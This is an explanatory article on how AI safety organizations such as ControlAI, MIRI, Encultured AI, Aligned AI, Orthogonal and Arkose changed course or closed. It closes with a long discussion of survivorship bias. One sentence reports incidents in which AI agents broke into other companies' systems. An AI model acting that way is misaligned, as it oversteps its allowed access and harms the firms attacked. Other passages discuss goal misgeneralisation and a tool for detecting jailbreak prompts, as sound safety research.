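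The statement notes that prominent scientists and company leaders have called for action on extinction risk, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but does not ask for a ban. Labour had made that promise in its election manifesto, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out, so a Labour politician could sign without departing from party policy.

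Supporters can also want different things. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognizing superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and investing seriously in Britain's own AI. These goals are compatible, but Miotti and colleagues worry that governments will take half-measures unless they are specifically concerned about extinction. A broad statement makes that problem harder to see.

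ControlAI had fewer staff abroad. By May 2026 its one employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the equivalent of 1.2 employees had briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI takes credit for several Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where Leahy, Alfour and Miotti testified.

### Bills, and who can take credit for them

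ControlAI's influence is easiest to trace in Britain, where its staff helped write legislation.

| Date (2026) | Proposal | ControlAI's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | British "kill switch" amendment | Advised on the drafting | The Commons had not considered it by May |
| 8 September | British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Wrote the draft | The government declined to back it |
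| 23 September | US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Supported it publicly | Not law |

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, introduced both British proposals. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel later used PoliticsHome to urge the House of Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn.

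ControlAI wrote the September bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict work that leads towards it and require the government to seek a global ban. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government was considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it adopts any, ControlAI and everyone else who raised the alarm that summer could plausibly claim some of the credit.

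Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. ControlAI's role in the bill is unclear. The group had been briefing Congress for months and told Pinsent Masons that it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. However, the sponsors' announcement of 3 September did not mention ControlAI. It focused on recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which would have worried Congress even without lobbying. Other groups also support the bill, including the environmental organization Food & Water Watch, in its petition *Congress*.

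The two bills define their target differently. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models of late 2026 arguably qualify already. The British bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading human authorities. This definition is closer to what people actually fear, but developers may not know whether a system meets it until they have trained it. Legislators therefore have to identify and restrict the steps that lead to such a system.

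ControlAI also supported a more limited American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, Leahy called it "a great step in the right direction" but said the risk of extinction needed further work.

None of this has changed the law. ControlAI can fairly claim credit for the signatures, most of the meetings and the text of a British bill. It has also helped get parliaments to discuss extinction, including in two House of Lords debates. But it still has little access to those in power. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. The counts are not directly comparable because ControlAI mostly lobbies ordinary members of Parliament, but ministers decide what a government bill contains.

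### MIRI made the same turn

MIRI also moved from alignment research into politics, after two decades. This suggests that Conjecture's founders may not have made the change just because they were new to the research and gave up too soon.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the development of AI. By 2005 he and his colleagues were focusing on its dangers, and they later did mathematical research on how to design an AI that would stay friendly to people. In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, a change it announced in January 2024. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. It also continued some technical research.

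MIRI's proposals are close to ControlAI's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes an agreement that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified in the same series of Canadian hearings as Leahy.

Inexperience cannot explain MIRI's decision, and disappointing sales cannot either, because MIRI had no product and lived on donations. Open Philanthropy had granted it $7.7 million in 2020, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it several million dollars' worth of the currency in 2021. MIRI's decision therefore makes it more likely that Leahy's change of mind was sincere, even if Conjecture's weak business made it easier to act on.

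But MIRI and Conjecture did not reach their views independently. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, where Conjecture published much of its research, and the two groups had been reading and arguing with each other for years. So their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right about the risk than it would be if they had investigated it separately.

Believing that the risk is high doesn't necessarily lead people into politics either. Sharkey, Braun and Black had worked at Conjecture and seen its research fall short, and all three appear to have gone on to technical safety work elsewhere. Leahy and Yudkowsky also believed that no technical programme, including their own, would succeed in time. Inexperience may still help explain why Conjecture's leaders changed their minds about politics in little more than a year.

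## Other new organizations that changed purpose, shrank or closed

Conjecture's founders wrote a great deal about why they changed course. Most founders of the period wrote less, so it is harder to tell whether their organizations ran out of money, gave up on an idea or found a better one. There is enough evidence to compare five cases. Two companies, Encultured AI and Aligned AI, offered products that were only loosely related to their original research. Two nonprofits, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy, closed because donors stopped funding them. A third nonprofit, Orthogonal, published an ambitious mathematical plan, and it is unclear whether anyone there is still working on it.

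### Encultured AI: from a video game to healthcare

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, co-founded Encultured AI in Oakland, California. McAleese dated its founding to 2022, when Critch began working there full time, but *Encultured AI*, a Protocol Labs page for job seekers, gives 2021.

In August 2022 Encultured AI announced that it would build a platform where researchers could run safety and alignment experiments. It needed a business to support the platform and nearly chose healthcare. Helping patients would have raised many of the questions that interested the founders, and governments are not very afraid of each other's progress in medicine. But privacy rules made healthcare data hard to get, so the company chose a video game instead.

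Encultured AI intended the game as a test for experimental AI. Large numbers of people would play it in different ways and develop their own customs. Researchers would then add an AI and watch what happened to the players. If the AI spoiled the game, by wrecking what people had built or changing the culture in ways they disliked, its developers should probably not let it act on its own in the real world. The company hoped to eventually challenge the leading laboratories to produce an AI that played in ways people would end up endorsing. The founders thought their commercial and safety aims would support each other, since a more enjoyable game would attract more players and be a better test. Players might also notice kinds of harm that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark.

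Readers raised two serious objections. One was that a capable AI would realise it was in a game, and its good behaviour would then reveal little about how it would act elsewhere. An AI that ruined the game would still be a bad sign, and Encultured's announcement claimed little more than that, but a laboratory that passed the challenge would learn much less than it might think.

The other objection was that making a successful online game is very hard. One reader, who had worked on several failed game projects, estimated a roughly 80% chance that the team would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. Another asked why Encultured did not add its AI to a game that people already played, such as Minecraft. The team did have experience with games, however. It included Brandon Reinhart, a professional developer since 1998 who had spent 12 years at Valve, a major game company.

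VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), an entry in a commercial database, lists the company's total funding as $4.1 million, with the last round announced in March 2023, but no more reliable source confirms this.

By 2024 Encultured had left games for healthcare. It now does business as HealthcareAgents and has tried other brand names, including BayesMed and HealWith, according to Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*. A patient can hire the company to gather their medical records, research a health question and prepare questions for a doctor's appointment. Staff do this work with AI tools they build as they go, and they do not train AI on sensitive patient data.

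### Critch's case for healthcare

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) explained how this was supposed to reduce the risk from AI. He put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction at about 85%. This combined a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems with a further 50% chance that they would keep control at first, then gradually hand over the economy until machines could run it without them. In the second case, people would die out from causes such as pollution, war or a lack of resources.

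Because of these numbers, he did not spend most of his time on controlling AI. People avoid the first disaster in 65% of cases, but the second follows in 50 of those 65, or about 77%. If researchers solved the control problem completely and nothing else changed, the chance of survival would rise only from 15% to about 23%. Removing the second danger instead would raise it to 65%.

Critch thought the second danger was possible because some people would accept it. From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that 1% to 10% of AI developers were comfortable with machines replacing humanity. An AI that obeyed such people perfectly would not protect everyone else. He proposed strengthening industries that exist to serve people, such as healthcare, farming and education. Companies in these industries have a commercial interest in keeping their customers alive and can lobby for laws that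 do so.

Readers of the Alignment Forum version, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, asked what would keep these industries powerful if the machine economy grew much faster. Critch answered that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power, and he gave them about a 15% chance of doing so. This mostly restates the problem. Another reader pointed out that most people with power would strongly oppose extinction, so the difficulty might be getting them to recognise the danger in time. That would be a reason to work on better forecasting and public reasoning.

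The link between the theory and the company is also weak. Healthcare is already one of the largest industries in the world, so a small firm that helps patients prepare for appointments adds almost nothing to its political influence. Critch partly allowed for this, writing that he would be content if only some of his bets succeeded and that he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity did not survive.

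The dates don't fit well with the idea that Encultured changed direction because its co-founder Critch changed his mind about the risk. He had decided by about 2016 that dangers involving many AI systems were more neglected than the danger from a single one, and by 2021 that he should work on them through a business. Both decisions came before the game, and he had nearly chosen healthcare in 2022. His views explain why healthcare attracted him, but not why work on the game stopped. The company's blog later described healthcare as a likely next step after gaming, but that doesn't settle whether the game failed or the founders lost interest. Two years after the announcement, a reader asked Critch for a post-mortem in case another team wanted to take up the idea.

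Lack of grants was probably not why Critch started a company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $898,000 for his research at Berkeley in the first half of 2021, the year he co-founded Encultured. It lists no grant to Encultured, but one would have been awkward because Critch advises the fund.

### Aligned AI and the coin at the end of the level

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong started Aligned AI in Oxford. Armstrong had been a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. In March 2022, he wrote in *We're Aligned AI, AMA* that the plan was to develop alignment methods that would work at scale and distribute them to the companies building powerful AI.

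The company's main idea was concept extrapolation, which Armstrong discussed at length with Filan (2022) in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI learns a concept from a limited set of examples, then encounters situations in which the concept could mean several things. A person usually knows how to extend the concept. Armstrong wanted AI systems to extend concepts as a person would, or at least to notice when they could be extended in more than one way.

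The company's best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels that a program generates. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right. The AI player, or agent, gets a reward for reaching it, but it could have learned either of two goals: get the coin, or go to the right. If R₁ is the reward for getting the coin and R₂ the reward for going right, then for every training level x

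R₁(x) = R₂(x)

The rewards therefore contain no evidence about which goal the designers intended. In terms of probability, the odds between the two goals after training are the same as before:

P(coin | data) / P(right | data) = P(coin) / P(right)

Training on a million more levels of the same kind would not change this, because the agent learns whichever goal is easier, and going right is simpler than recognising a coin. When researchers move the coin, a standard agent runs past it to the end of the level and picks it up only by accident. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. It worries alignment researchers because a more capable agent would pursue the wrong purpose more effectively.

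Aligned AI's program, ACE (short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also explored levels in which the coin was not at the right-hand wall. It received no rewards there, but it learned that the coin and the wall were not always together. It then went back to its training data and found two goals that fitted, reaching the coin and reaching the wall. Armstrong and colleagues explained the procedure in *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants*. Once the agent has separated the goals, it can follow a prudent policy that serves both until a person says which is right.

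Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported in *CoinRun* that ACE solved the challenge without any new information about rewards. Kahn (2023) wrote in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that the company presented this as a major breakthrough in AI safety.

The experiment neatly demonstrates a real problem, but "breakthrough" is too strong a word. The agent could learn from the new levels that two goals were possible, but not which one people wanted. Prudence worked because the goals hardly conflict in CoinRun, where a character can take the coin and then run to the right. But if a chatbot has learned from answers that were both true and popular, and the true answer to a customer's question is unwelcome, no reply will satisfy both goals and somebody has to choose between them.

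A system can learn which goal people intend by asking them relatively few questions. With n possible goals, it needs at least log₂ n yes-or-no answers to identify the right one, so ten well-chosen questions could be enough for 1,000 goals. But this works only if the correct goal is among the 1,000. In CoinRun, the researchers knew both candidates in advance, but for a concept such as human welfare, nobody knows how to produce a list that certainly includes the right interpretation.

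Meanwhile, Aligned AI developed products that businesses could use sooner. In 2022 it released an open-source program that checks prompts for attempts to make ChatGPT break its rules. It later offered EquitAI, which limits gender bias in a language model's output, and faAIr, which ranks models by bias. EquitAI and faAIr won a prize at the CogX technology festival in September 2023, according to the company's press release in Silicon Canals, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*.

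The company broadened its work rather than clearly changing direction, since the CoinRun paper came out in the same month as the prize. It probably developed the products because companies already worried about biased or rule-breaking chatbots, whereas few customers would pay for a solution to goal misgeneralisation. It is unclear how the company paid for its research or what happened to it after 2023. It produced a public method and a useful result on a standard test.

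### Orthogonal's formal goal

Concept extrapolation starts with examples and tries to work out what people meant. Orthogonal, a nonprofit based in Europe, tried to avoid examples by writing down a goal in mathematics. Tamsin Leake co-founded it in 2023 and became its head of research. The organization worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. In its announcement, *Orthogonal*, it said it expected to make significant progress within months to years and wanted a method that would still work for superintelligence.

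Orthogonal set out the two parts of the plan soon afterwards. One was to construct a formal goal that would lead to a good world if something pursued it. The other was to design an AI that could take any formal goal as input and choose actions that achieved it.

The candidate for the goal was QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. Suppose a person opens a computer file containing a question and, after a fixed time, perhaps a day, saves an answer in a second file. Both files are strings of data that exist at a particular place and time. The formal goal identifies them in a mathematical description of the world and defines A(q) as the answer the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question, q. The AI's task is to act on these answers, for instance on the person's answer to what a good world would be like.

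The person never has to answer most of these questions, since A describes what would have happened. An answer can also include notes for another imagined interval, so in principle the person could think about a problem for thousands of days.

This avoids the need to define human values or ordinary physical objects. In an example researchers sometimes use, the designers of an AI that should make as many diamonds as possible would have to specify what counts as a diamond in a way that survives any discovery about physics. Orthogonal considered this harder than alignment itself, because QACI only has to identify some data and the human who caused it. The drawback is that the person in the interval gets all the power, so the AI would fill the universe with diamonds if that person really wanted it to.

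Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. This document is the main thing Orthogonal left to other researchers. Even if it contains no mistakes, the plan lacks its second part, because nobody knows how to make a trained model pursue exactly the formula it is given. An AI would also have to estimate A, because computing it exactly would mean simulating a person and their surroundings. If the estimate were wrong in a way that suited the AI's other tendencies, the formula's precision would offer no protection.

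Orthogonal was short of money from the beginning. It said in its announcement that it would hire more researchers if it could afford to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $55,000 in the second half of 2023, which would have paid for one Conjecture employee for about two months. In the same round, Apollo Research received $643,000 and Timaeus, another new research group, received $455,000. The fund lists no later grant to Orthogonal, although it was still interested in the subject and gave the Agent Foundations Field Network about $244,000 in 2025 and $203,000 in 2026. Orthogonal may have been turned down, or it may not have applied.

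It is also unclear whether Orthogonal still exists in practice. In March 2026 Leake's Alignment Forum profile still described her as its co-founder and head of research, but people often leave old profiles unchanged. There is no announcement or evidence of lost staff to show that it has declined.

### Arkose: calls to experienced researchers

Arkose contacted people who already had careers in machine learning and helped them move into AI safety. Vael Gates, a former postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, founded it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $683,000 in the first half of 2023.

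Arkose staff emailed researchers and engineers, with slightly different messages for universities and companies. They offered those who replied a one-to-one call, in which they discussed AI risk, suggested reading and introduced people who could help. Arkose also ran other support programmes. The funding overview concluded that leaders and mentors were scarcer than recruits. If so, an experienced engineer was more useful to the field than another student, and could contribute sooner.

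According to Arkose, Gates handed over to Victoria Brook after about six months of calls and took a job at FAR AI, a larger safety organization, but stayed on as an adviser. Arkose spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, about 16 a month, and reported that 78% of them said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Arkose explained in an appeal for donations that its feedback came from the 51% who responded immediately after the call. If the same response rate applies to the whole period, about 124 of the 311 people, or 40%, reported a benefit. People who enjoyed the call were probably more likely to respond, and saying a call helped is much easier than changing careers.

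The $683,000 grant works out at about $2,200 a call, and other donors may have added to this. It could still have been good value if the calls caused three people to become safety researchers. Each would then have cost about $228,000, less than the overview's estimate for one Conjecture employee for a year. But donors could not easily check whether the calls had such an effect. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications, Arkose replied that it was being careful with private data, which made it hard to describe individual successes. It shared a graph of responses to a six-month survey instead.

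In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones, according to its closing post, *Arkose is Closing*. None gave it enough to continue. It warned that it would have to wind down within weeks, and it closed in 2025.

Arkose blamed a lack of funding. This is true but incomplete, and the funders' reasons are mostly unknown because they gave Arkose very little feedback and often none. Its staff guessed that funders worried clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off AI safety for good. A sympathetic reader said that no other organization was doing the same work and regretted that funders had not explained more. Without the funders' reasons, people planning a similar organization can't tell whether the idea, the evidence or the team was at fault.

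Gates later moved again, to Humans in Control, according to FAR AI's page on *Vael Gates*.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023, tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers of the most dangerous systems to get a permit from a new federal agency. Its staff met lawmakers and their aides, much as ControlAI does in Britain, on the theory that good policy ideas reach legislators only if someone brings them.

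In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, appealed unsuccessfully for more money, writing that the center would otherwise have to shut down within 30 days. The field's usual donors had refused to continue supporting it. He thought the center's work had been extremely important and successful, and warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

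*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a sympathetic account of the closure, accepted that the center had made mistakes, including in hiring. But it argued that donors set an unreasonably high standard for advocacy and favoured research because of how they were organized.

Grant records only partly support that last claim. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $288,000 to the Center for AI Policy and $1.62 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also lobbies. In 2025 it gave $1.64 million to the AI Policy Institute and $516,000 to Encode, both advocacy groups, and nothing to the Center for AI Policy, which may have closed before the fund decided. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was evidently willing to pay for advocacy but preferred other groups to do it. Open Philanthropy spent nearly five times as much on AI safety that year, so a bias there would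 have mattered far more, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants don't show whether one existed.

It is also hard to judge whether the center had been succeeding, because meetings and draft bills are visible but legislation takes years and has many causes. The center closed more than a year before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, so even if its early briefings helped, it could not use the opportunity.

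### Comparing the causes

| Organization | Original plan | Latest known position | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encultured AI | Video game for testing AI | Healthcare service | Founder's interest in healthcare; fate of the game unclear |
| Aligned AI | Concept extrapolation | Research and commercial tools in 2023 | Probably demand from customers |
| Orthogonal | Formal goal for superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown; little money |
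| Arkose | Calls to experienced researchers | Closed in 2025 | No new grants |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying Congress | Closed in 2025 | No new grants, and mistakes in hiring |

No founder in the table is known to have announced that the original idea had failed. Conjecture's leaders did so in their 2022 retrospective, and Adam Shimi did so for his incubator, Refine. These unusual admissions are a large part of why people can learn from Conjecture and Refine. An organization has little reason to publish a failure while it is raising money, and after it closes, nobody is paid to write about it.

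Lack of money is the best-documented cause, but it is seldom the whole cause. The field had more money after these closures. The Long-Term Future Fund has also decided to close, partly because other grantmakers have grown much larger since it began in 2017. The fund reported significant interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars. So Arkose and the Center for AI Policy closed because donors preferred other projects. A donor may turn a group down because the idea is poor, the staff are weak, the results are hard to measure or another group does the job better, and all of these look like a lack of funding from outside.

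There was similar confusion about why AI Safety Support, a slightly older group that helped newcomers, had announced it was closing. One reader asked about the causes other than funding, but another commenter said that as far as they knew there were none. The commenter added that the group could not simply restart if funding became available, because people who aren't paid find other jobs.

A company can switch to selling something else, which a grant-funded nonprofit usually can't do. Encultured could drop its game and look for patients, but Arkose had no customers to turn to when donors stopped paying for its calls to machine learning researchers. Companies are therefore more likely to survive by changing their purpose, while nonprofits are more likely to close with theirs unchanged, although five cases are too few to show how strong the tendency is. MIRI is an exception because it had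 enough donations to change its work and continue.

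## How survivorship bias distorts judgments about newcomers

Founders who fail seldom write about it, so most of what people know about new organizations comes from those that lasted. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. Researchers have studied it in bombers, investment funds and ordinary companies, and in some cases measured it.

### The missing bombers

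During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked out how to estimate the damage to aircraft that did not return. His memoranda appeared decades later as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

In one of Wald's invented examples, 400 bombers set out and 359 return, 240 of them without a hit. If enemy fire caused every loss, the other 160 must all have taken at least one hit. Wald also assumed that earlier hits did not make a plane easier to bring down. If a plane survives any one hit 85% of the time, the 68 planes that returned with a single hit represent 68 / 0.85 = 80 planes that took exactly one. The same calculation for planes with two, three and four hits brings the total to about 160, so 85% fits the data.

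Wald could then compare the parts of the plane.

| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The returning planes had twice as many hits on the fuselage as on the engines. The engines had fewer hits than their size would predict because many planes with damaged engines had crashed, so the higher count on the fuselage was not a good reason to strengthen it.

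If all the hits on the returning planes were in one area, perhaps no bullet had struck the other area, or perhaps every hit there was fatal. To tell which, Wald needed information from beyond those planes about where bullets landed. He thought it could come from the known spread of the guns or from test firing with dummy bullets. For AI safety organizations, the equivalent is a record of every one that started.

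Wald's memoranda are purely technical. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found no advice in them to put armour on the engines, which is what Wald tells the military in the popular version of the story. However, Casselman quotes a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald's methods accounted for the missing planes.

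### The size of the error

Let s be the share of a group that survives, S the survivors' mean value and F the mean value of the rest. The true mean is

M = sS + (1 − s)F

Someone who looks only at survivors will report S, which is too high by

S − M = (1 − s)(S − F)

The error is large when many members have left and they did much worse than those that stayed. It is zero if survival was unrelated to value, and negative if the members that left were better.

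Suppose 20 organizations start. Six survive and do work worth 10 each, in arbitrary units, and the other 14 do work worth 2 each before they close. The mean for all 20 is (60 + 28) / 20 = 4.4, but the survivors' mean is 10. Looking only at survivors therefore overstates the mean by 5.6, which equals the share of organizations that closed (0.7) times the difference between the two groups' means (8).

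Economists have measured the bias in mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and other assets. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995) tracked all the funds in their sample that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged into others. A group fixed at one date like this, before anyone knows the outcomes, is called a cohort.

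*A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001) reports that, after adjusting for risk, surviving funds trailed the market indexes used for comparison by 0.13% a year and funds that disappeared trailed them by 2.88%, a difference of 2.75 points. Elton and colleagues applied these averages to 342 funds, of which 125 had merged or closed by the end of 1993. Multiplying the share of funds that disappeared by the difference in returns gives an error of (125 / 342) × 2.75, or about one percentage point a year. Their original estimate was 0.9. The average fund trailed the market by only about 0.7 points a year, so a list of survivors could make it look as if the average fund beat the market.

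### False signs of skill

Survivorship can also make luck look like skill, as Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. In a hypothetical market, 100 steady funds earn 5% every year, and 100 risky funds each gain 20% or lose 10% on a yearly coin toss. Both kinds earn 5% on average. If funds close after any losing year, about 25 risky funds remain after two years, and each has gained 20% twice. Among the survivors, the best funds in the first year were also the best in the second, although no manager had any skill.

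The direction of the bias depends on how the weak members drop out. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) found evidence that real funds disappear after several poor years. A fund that survives a bad year has therefore often had a good one close to it, so survivors' results look less consistent than those of all funds. Carpenter and Lynch's *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* simulated funds that closed after one bad period, and found that the false persistence this created was always smaller than the persistence reported in then-recent studies. Survivorship bias is therefore not a reason to dismiss every pattern among survivors.

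AI safety organizations probably resemble the real funds in this respect. Many have grants or reserves that let them outlast one failed project, so a single bad year seldom ends them.

### How boldness can look best

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, applied the same reasoning to management in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He argued that a risky practice can seem to improve performance among surviving companies even if it makes no difference in the full population. It can even look best when it is worse, as in this invented example:

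| | Bold ventures | Cautious ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 10 | 10 |
| Survived | 2, worth 20 each | 8, worth 6 each |
| Failed | 8, worth 0 each | 2, worth 1 each |
| Mean of survivors | 20 | 6 |
| True mean | 4 | 5 |

Looking only at survivors overstates the value of boldness by 16 and that of caution by 1, which is enough to reverse their ranking. An observer who sees two impressive bold companies cannot tell whether this has happened without knowing how many others tried. If only five bold ventures had started and three had failed, the true mean would be 8 and boldness would have been the better strategy. If eight had started and six had failed, the two strategies would have tied at 5.

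Denrell told Krakovsky (2004), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he got the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought people would need the same traits "to fail spectacularly", since a founder who gives up early or can't raise money has little to lose.

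Survivorship bias applies well to people who want to change the direction of AI safety research. They have to persist with an idea that most of the field doubts and persuade someone to pay for it. Conjecture's founders did both, raising about $10 million for an unproven team. A study of the field's most influential founders would probably find that they were all persistent and persuasive, but it would not show that these traits made success more likely.

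Denrell also saw that even with better data, people would tend to call much the same decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it did not.

### Closed organizations disappear from lists

Judging newcomers by what the organizations in a current directory have achieved can leave out those that closed. Directory maintainers have good reason to remove closed groups, because job seekers and donors want to know who is active. Fund databases had the same defect for years. McDonald (2004) reported in *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns* that the databases most used by fund companies and the media erased the records of funds that had merged or closed.

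An old copy of a directory can identify groups that have since closed, but assessing them also requires records of their work. The CRSP database, which many finance researchers used, had "Survivor Bias Free" in its title and listed defunct funds as well as active ones. But it had no monthly returns for 51 small funds, and Elton and colleagues found that all but one of these had merged or closed. Researchers who averaged the monthly returns unknowingly left these funds out and overstated performance by about 0.36 percentage points a year. The same can happen when a research group's name is still on a list but its website and papers are gone, so an assessment of the available work will mostly cover survivors.

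Small organizations are the most likely to be missing. In the same study, 54% of the small funds disappeared between 1977 and 1993, compared with 22% of the larger ones. If AI safety groups are similar, a list of well-known newcomers will understate how many failed, even if it was written at the time.

Survivorship bias also grows with time. Carhart and colleagues found that the bias in fund returns rose from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to about one point in samples longer than 15 years. People have had two decades to forget the AI safety groups that failed in the 2000s, but many still remember those that failed in 2023. Comparing the newcomers of 2021 to 2023 with the older groups that survived is therefore unfair to the newcomers.

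### Survivors retell their history

Denrell pointed out that failing companies either go out of business or try something else. In both cases, information about the unsuccessful strategy becomes scarce.

Some fund managers have created survivorship bias on purpose. A paper summarised by Benefits Canada studied mergers of Canadian internet-commerce funds between 2001 and 2004. The rules let a company delete a poor fund's history by merging it with another fund, which made the merged funds look considerably better than they were.

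Survivorship bias can also distort judgments about how well newcomers choose research agendas. If ten organizations each abandon two agendas and succeed with a third, their current websites will show only the ten successes out of 30 attempts. Each founder will then seem to have known from the start where the field should go.

Founders can give this impression without lying. A website has to describe what the organization does now, and the final agenda often comes partly from the early plans. Encultured AI had considered healthcare before it chose gaming, but someone who read only about its healthcare service would not learn about the game.

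Launch announcements and archived pages are the best protection against later retellings of what a startup set out to do. Investment funds present a similar problem, because some changed their stated objective so that their results would compare better with those of their new peers. To correct for this, Carhart and colleagues rebuilt the yearly record of objectives and removed the short-lived changes. In their data, changing objective improved a fund's relative result for the previous year by an average of only 0.61 points, whereas an earlier study had found 9.8. Retelling may therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and only dated documents can settle how much.

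A successful pivot is still an achievement. It is evidence that the team could recognise and recover from a mistake, which is a different ability from seeing a better direction before the rest of the field.

### Candid failures stand in for silent ones

Reading about failures reduces the bias, but the failures with published accounts are not typical either. In the example of the 20 invented organizations, suppose that four of the 14 closed groups published retrospectives. These four had done work worth 5 each, and the other ten had done work worth 0.8 each, so the average for all 14 is still 2. A reader who assumes that the ten resembled the four will estimate the mean for all 20 at (60 + 70) / 20 = 6.5, which is closer to the truth than 10 but still well above 4.4.

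There is some reason to expect an error in this direction, because a group with more staff, publications and readers has more to write about and more people asking what happened. Conjecture published a long retrospective, while Orthogonal, which had much less money, went quiet.

Candour can make a group look worse than equally successful groups that disclose less. Adam Shimi, for example, gave Refine a score of zero out of five. A programme with the same results would have looked better if it had reported only how much its participants enjoyed themselves.

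The published reasons for failure are probably unrepresentative too. Arkose and the Center for AI Policy both blamed a lack of funding, which founders can discuss without embarrassing anyone on the team. Founders who quarrelled or lost faith in their idea have less reason to write a public account. People who rely on published retrospectives are therefore likely to overestimate the importance of money.

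Even specialists with good records can't trace every unreported failure. Of 725 funds that had disappeared, Carhart and colleagues could not find an exact end date for 250, and for 53 of those they found no returns. They warned that their figures therefore probably understated survivorship bias. AI safety organizations have no standard measure like a monthly return, so the gaps in their record are likely to be worse.

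### Ideas outlive organizations

The errors described so far mostly make a group of newcomers look better than it was. A group can also look worse than it was when other people keep using its ideas after it has closed or moved on, as they did with sparse autoencoders after Conjecture stopped working on interpretability.

Suppose one of the 14 closed groups in the example published a method that later proved worth 30 to a large, established laboratory. An observer who counts only what each group produced before closing will still put the mean for all 20 groups at 4.4. Including the later use raises that mean to (88 + 30) / 20 = 5.9, and the closed groups' mean from 2 to about 4.1. The observer has probably also credited the 30 to the laboratory, so the comparison understates the newcomers' value and overstates the laboratory's.

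If a surviving newcomer uses the method instead, and the survivors' total of 60 already includes the 30, the mean for all the newcomers stays at 4.4. But half of the survivors' apparent value then came from a group that closed. Crediting that group lowers the survivors' mean from 10 to 5, which leaves them only slightly ahead of the failures.

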